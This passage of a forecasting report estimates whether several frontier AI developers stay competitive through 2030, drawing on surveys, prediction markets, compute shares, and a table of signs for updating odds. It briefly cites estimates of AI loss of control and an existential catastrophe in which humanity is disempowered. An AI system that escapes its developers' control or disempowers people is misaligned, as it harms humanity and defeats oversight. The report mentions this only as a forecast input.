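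There is much less published evidence on whether followers would keep up. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) places five scenarios on two separate axes, one for the speed of progress and one for how concentrated development is, but doesn't give their probabilities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that an intelligence explosion might not give the leader a decisive advantage, because a developer moving that fast could lose control of its own systems. That is a good argument about who ends up with power, but the leader's loss of control wouldn't raise the followers' scores.

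The distribution of compute is more directly relevant. In Metaculus' *Highest percentage of overall compute capacity held by a single organisation* (2025), 85 forecasters expected the largest holder to have about 25% of the world's computing capacity at the start of 2028. That would leave enough capacity for two or three well-equipped rivals if the other owners used theirs for frontier models or rented it to developers.

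### What foreign-policy experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations survey collected 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Brandt and Segal report that 46% of respondents expected the ability to build frontier AI to be concentrated in 2035 and 54% expected it to spread. Only 10% placed the slider near the middle, between 40 and 60.

Older respondents were much more likely to expect diffusion:

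| Age | Respondents | Expect concentration |
|---|---|---|
| 35 to 49 | 65 | 61% |
| 50 to 64 | 64 | 53% |
| 65 and over | 95 | 32% |

The difference between the youngest and oldest groups is too large to be due to chance. It also affects the headline figure, because people aged 65 or over made up 41% of those who gave their age. If the three groups were weighted equally, concentration would get about 49%.

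The survey also asked how certain events within the next three years would change respondents' estimates. More than 60% said that nationalising a frontier developer would concentrate capabilities, and more than 60% said the same of a serious accident. The share was 53% for a military conflict or acute crisis between the United States and China, and 43% for a binding international treaty. More than 65% thought capabilities would spread if a major open-source model matched the frontier, or if a coalition of countries in the Global South built shared computing infrastructure and trained its own models. Most respondents (54%) expected mass protests against AI to have minimal effect, while 25% expected them to spread capabilities and 22% expected them to concentrate capabilities.

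The answers on nationalisation and conflict point in the same direction as the estimates here. The treaty answer is harder to interpret because a treaty's effect depends on what it limits, which the question didn't specify.

This is consistent with a 60% chance for the three-developer test, because the survey counts three close rivals as concentrated. The 46% can't be used as an estimate of monopoly, because the slider had no position for a single leader. Another question in the questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, applies the term "genuine multipolarity" only to five or more actors at or near the frontier, so today's frontier might not qualify.

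The sample also has limits. CFR recruited its own members and members of partner institutes. Among respondents who gave details, 84% were based in North America. Only 17% worked mainly in AI or computer science research. Their views on conflict and treaties probably deserve more weight than their views on whether a Chinese developer can stay within a year of the frontier.

### Other published probabilities

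Published estimates of the probability of a single dominant power range from 3% to 64%, mostly because the questions differ. Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) stood at 33% with 59 forecasters. An earlier copy of the question showed 50% with 54 forecasters, with a range of 17% to 74%. A 17-point fall with only five more forecasters suggests that the forecasters didn't hold the earlier estimate very firmly.

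The Metaculus question *Will a single AI company dominate the world economy?* (2024) stood at 3%, with a range of 1% to 14%. It concerns the situation five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and a company could be years ahead on every benchmark without dominating the world economy. A play-money prediction market, *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*, put the probability of a single superintelligence becoming more powerful than any government at 64%. Few people had traded on it, and the person who created it decides how it resolves.

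*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* is about nations. It gives a two-thirds chance that the leading project tries for sole dominance and a one-quarter chance that such an attempt avoids catastrophe, so a unipolar outcome has a probability of about 17%. It gives a one-third chance of an attempt at a multipolar outcome and a three-quarters chance that this avoids catastrophe, so a multipolar outcome has a probability of 25%. The remaining 58% is existential catastrophe, meaning that humanity is destroyed or disempowered. If catastrophe is excluded, the split is 40% unipolar and 60% multipolar. This is close to the fast forecaster's pessimism about the two-country test, but dominance over other nations requires far more than a twelve-month lead in public models.

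The 16% chance of a lone developer is towards the lower end of these figures. Its deadline is much earlier than most of theirs, which lowers the probability, but a lone developer at any single year-end is enough to count, which raises it, so the two differences partly cancel out.

A 2023 workshop asked forecasters how many actors would be at the forefront when transformative AI arrives, which makes it the closest match to the three-developer test. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports a median of four, with quartiles of two and seven. It defines transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The quartiles imply that participants considered one or two actors quite possible but a single actor unlikely. However, an actor counted if it had used at least a tenth of the leader's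 training compute, which is easier than staying within six months of the leader. Each question also had only five or six forecasters on average.

Forecasts of government control are much higher than the 4% chance used here for a merged project, but they cover a takeover of any AI company or project, so the seizure of one small firm would be enough. Even nationalising OpenAI would leave three separately controlled developers. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) stood at 20% for a takeover before 2029. On Kalshi, a real-money prediction market, the price for a takeover before 2030 was 37% on 18 March 2026, according to PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project* (2026). Octagon AI shows that price moving between 34% and 43%.

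*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports that six professional forecasters and five policy experts gave a 34% chance, with a 90% interval of 11% to 61%, that a government-led project builds the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming such an AI is built in the United States by 2035. Participants had first seen data on 35 earlier American innovations, which showed that the government had led 78% of megaprojects but only 23% of past AI developments.

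Most forms of government leadership wouldn't merge the frontier developers. Participants gave 9% to a single private contractor, 4% to a government laboratory, 4% to nationalising a company partway through and 3% to legal compulsion. A government-led consortium, at 14%, comes closest to a merged project. Adding all ten extra points to the government risk would lower the three-developer figure from 58% to 52% and the two-developer figure from 82% to 74%, before the adjustment for overlap. That probably overstates the effect, because the workshop's deadline is almost five years later and companies in a consortium could keep training their own models.

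## Signs that should move the estimate

A lot of news about frontier developers will appear before the last check in December 2030. Each item should move the estimate according to how much more likely we would be to see it if competition were going to end than if it were going to last.

Suppose a forecaster gives continued rivalry a 75% chance and then sees a sign that is three times as likely if rivalry ends. Out of 1,000 possible futures, rivalry lasts in 750 and ends in 250. If the sign appears in 10% of the futures where rivalry lasts and 30% of those where it ends, it appears in 75 of each. Rivalry lasts in half of the 150 futures with the sign, so the chance of continued rivalry is now 50%.

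Odds give the same answer faster:

new odds = old odds ÷ (chance of the sign if rivalry ends / chance of the sign if it lasts)

A 75% chance is odds of 3 to 1. Dividing by three gives 1 to 1, or 50%.

The absence of the sign is also evidence. The sign is absent from 675 of the futures where rivalry lasts and 175 of those where it ends, so the chance of continued rivalry when it is absent is 79%. A forecaster who lowers the estimate when the sign appears should therefore raise it slightly when it doesn't.

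### Ten signs and their thresholds

The last column starts from the previous section's estimates and applies each sign alone.

| Sign | Threshold | Where to look, and how often | Test | Odds | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lead on private benchmarks | On two of three chosen tests, no rival has matched the leader's score from six months earlier, and this is still true 60 days later | Artificial Analysis and the benchmark makers, after most big releases | Two-developer | ÷5 | 84% → 51% |
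| Best models kept internal | The leader holds back a finished model for over six months | Company safety reports and METR's reviews, several times a year | Two-country | ÷2 | 66% → 49% |
| Research speed-up at one developer | One developer improves at three times its earlier pace, while rivals' comparable figures stay below 1.5 | Company safety reports and METR's reviews, several times a year | Three-developer | ÷2 | 60% → 43% |
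| Failed funding round | One of the three leaders raises less than half its target and cuts its planned compute | Quarterly accounts for listed companies, press reports for others | Three-developer | ÷2 | 60% → 43% |
| Merger | Two developers within six months of the best sign a deal, or one hires most of the other's senior researchers | Company announcements, as they happen | Three-developer | ÷4 | 60% → 27% |
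| Rising share of compute | One developer uses over 30% of the world's AI compute before the end of 2028 | Epoch AI, at irregular intervals | Three-developer | ÷1.5 | 60% → 50% |
| Exclusive government programme | A government reserves chips, power or data for one leading developer and shuts out the others | Official orders and contract notices, as they happen | Three-developer | ÷2 | 60% → 43% |
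| New entrant in the top five | A developer comes within six months of the best for the first time, enters the top five and is still there 60 days later | Epoch AI, after most big releases | Three-developer | ×1.5 | 60% → 69% |
| Chinese model first on a private benchmark | It leads two of the three chosen tests for 30 days | The same pages as for a long lead | Two-country | ×2 | 66% → 80% |
| Shorter lags after a major release | Two Chinese flagship models in a row come out less than 60 days behind | Raschka's tracker, after most open-weight releases | Two-country | ×1.5 | 66% → 74% |

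The factors are judgements, but some can be checked against earlier estimates. A failed funding round followed by cuts in compute might give OpenAI a 70% chance of falling more than six months behind. If another company had an even chance of taking its place, the three-developer test would fail for this reason 35% of the time, instead of the 10% already in the estimate. The chance of passing would then fall from 60% to 60% × 0.65 / 0.90, or 43%, which matches the result of halving the odds.

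A merger needs a factor only until the deal closes. After that, anyone can simply count the developers that are left.

Each threshold has to go beyond what the estimate already assumes. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how long chips sit idle after delivery. OpenAI's share is about 11% if the delay is three months, and 14% if it is six. If its share grows by a third each year, OpenAI will reach 30% around the end of 2028, so reaching 30% should move the estimate only if it happens sooner.

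Private benchmarks need to be chosen carefully. *How far behind are open models* checked who had run each of its 17 benchmarks and found that, among the private ones, a single independent party had run every model on WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems), SimpleBench and METR's time horizons. But METR's tasks are becoming too easy for the best models. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. A leader could pull a year ahead without a test like that showing it. Epoch AI scores a model in a field only if the model gets between 5% and 95% on at least two tests, and a forecaster could use the same limits to decide when to replace a benchmark.

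Claims that AI is speeding up research should move the estimate only if measured capability starts rising faster. In March 2026 the median estimate among 130 Anthropic employees was that Mythos Preview had quadrupled their output, but the company thought the true figure was lower, according to The Decoder. By mid-August OpenAI was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation, but it didn't expect overall progress to rise as fast as such figures. Executives' statements are weaker evidence still. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors, as *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* reports, but the company's own safety report found no significant acceleration.

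A rival that publishes nothing may have sped up just as much. OpenAI plans to keep reporting and wants the law to require all frontier companies to report too. If the others stop publishing, a speed-up at one developer should get a factor of perhaps 1.3 instead of 2.

The government sign depends on exclusivity, not the amount of money. *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, from the Japanese technology site @IT, describes Chinese state support for Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, including a fund of about $8 billion. This support doesn't count, because spreading money over four rivals helps to keep several of them going. Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that in July some officials were said to favour a US government warning against using Chinese models. Such a warning wouldn't count either, because the models would still be public.

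Forecasters should name their benchmarks before a Chinese model comes out, because someone choosing them afterwards could make a model like Kimi K3 look close to the lead or far behind. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, according to scaling01. It came third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and second on AA-Briefcase, the same company's private test of office work. *Four frontier launches in eight days* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) puts it 36 Elo points behind Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, which means Fable 5 would win about 55% of direct comparisons under the usual Elo formula. But Kimi K3 was only tenth on the Vals Index, which tests practical agent work, @IT reports.

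The 60-day limit for shorter lags is just below the usual range. Raschka's lag tracker shows most open-weight models coming out two to six months behind, with Kimi K3.1 Pro near the lower end at 64 days. One release at 58 days would hardly differ from that, so the threshold is two in a row under 60 days.

### False alarms

Most of the factors are small because some of these signs will appear even if rivalry lasts. If each of the ten had an independent 10% chance a year of appearing by accident, at least one would appear in 65% of years.

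New releases cause most of the false alarms. First place on the ECI changes so often that a new leader is no evidence either way. When Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, it led the Intelligence Index by four points, and only Anthropic and OpenAI had models above 50. Artificial Analysis reports that by 17 July the lead was one point and six developers had models above 50. A forecaster who waited 60 days before reacting to a lead would have ignored both this one and the 33 days in autumn 2025 when OpenAI was alone at the frontier.

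Forecasters should also wait before changing the estimate on reports that a company is finished. In July, Mint rated Z.ai's GLM-5.2 above any Google model for agentic tasks. In August, Fortune (2026) described delayed models and departures at Google, and insiders wondering whether the company had lost its way. But Google had the top model on the Intelligence Index before the end of October.

Changes to an index can look like changes in the competition between developers. Artificial Analysis has used nine versions of its index in 2026, including four introduced in September. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 in July, but its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 53 on September's harder tests, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). A count of developers scoring above 50 would have dropped by more than half, although no model had got worse.

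Missing scores can have the same effect. Raschka keeps a gallery of open-weight models and found Artificial Analysis pages for 87 of them, but only 15 of those had a total score on the new version by 2 November. Forecasters can avoid this problem by storing the version and date with every score, as Raschka does, and comparing scores only within one version.

Lags measured soon after a big release tend to look too short. If a new leader sets records on ten tests and a follower matches three within two months, the average lag on those three is at most two months, but the follower is still behind on the other seven. *How far behind are open models* avoids this bias by dating each gap to the follower's release, not the leader's. It also warns that the first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky result, which can favour closed models because most benchmarks test more of them.

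Some news only repeats what forecasters already know. The September headline that Chinese open-weight models were "now just 4 months behind" came from an estimate of 4.4 months by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox and an advocate of open models. Epoch AI had already published a four-month estimate in May, so the headline wasn't evidence that the gap had shrunk.

### One event, several signs

Anthropic's deal to rent computing from SpaceX included all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, according to Epoch AI. The deal raised Anthropic's share of compute, left xAI with less for its own models and suggested that xAI was becoming less competitive. A forecaster who treated these as three separate pieces of evidence would have moved the estimate too far.

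The error grows quickly because the factors multiply. Suppose OpenAI fails to raise money, Anthropic takes over its data-centre leases and passes 30% of the world's compute, and the government then gives Anthropic an exclusive contract to keep military projects running. Multiplying the factors 2, 1.5 and 2 gives 6, and dividing the odds by 6 cuts the three-developer estimate from 60% to 20%. If the last two events followed from the first, only the first factor should count, and the estimate should be 43%.

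Later events can still change the estimate if they were not certain to happen. After a failed round at OpenAI, Anthropic's share might pass 30% in 60% of the futures where the test fails and 50% of those where it passes. The extra factor is 60/50, or 1.2, instead of 1.5, and the estimate falls to 38%.

Good news from a single release should also count as one event, with only the strongest factor used for each test. For example, a Chinese release could bring a new developer into the top five, take first place on private tests and shorten the lag on the same day.

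### When to review, and what to write down first

Recording scores once a month is enough, since most leads last longer than that and the thresholds require a second reading anyway. Funding and compute should be checked every three months, when listed companies publish their accounts, and the chance of rapid acceleration should be re-estimated twice a year. Epoch AI's last edition before 31 March each year settles the tests for the previous year-end. Only a merger, a government takeover or a war should prompt an immediate revision.

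The estimate should also rise with each check passed. If the central hazard stays constant, the chance of passing all the remaining three-developer checks rises from 63% after this month's pass to 71% a year later, then to 79% and 89% in the following two years. The new factors apply to the current figure, not to the original 60%. If most of the danger from faster research lies in 2029 and 2030, the estimate should rise more slowly at first.

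Before the first review, a forecaster should write down the starting estimates, the three private benchmarks and their versions, every threshold, and which signs are likely to share a cause. It also helps to name someone else to decide unclear cases, since a person who has publicly predicted consolidation will be tempted to count them as evidence for it.

For each sign, the record should give the factor, both probabilities and a deadline. For example, a forecaster might expect a failed round at one of the three leaders by the end of 2027 in 25% of the futures where the three-developer test fails and 12.5% of those where it passes. The overall chance of the sign is then 17.5%, which anyone can score when the deadline arrives. If no round has failed by then, the estimate should rise from 60% to about 64%, before allowing for the checks passed in the meantime.
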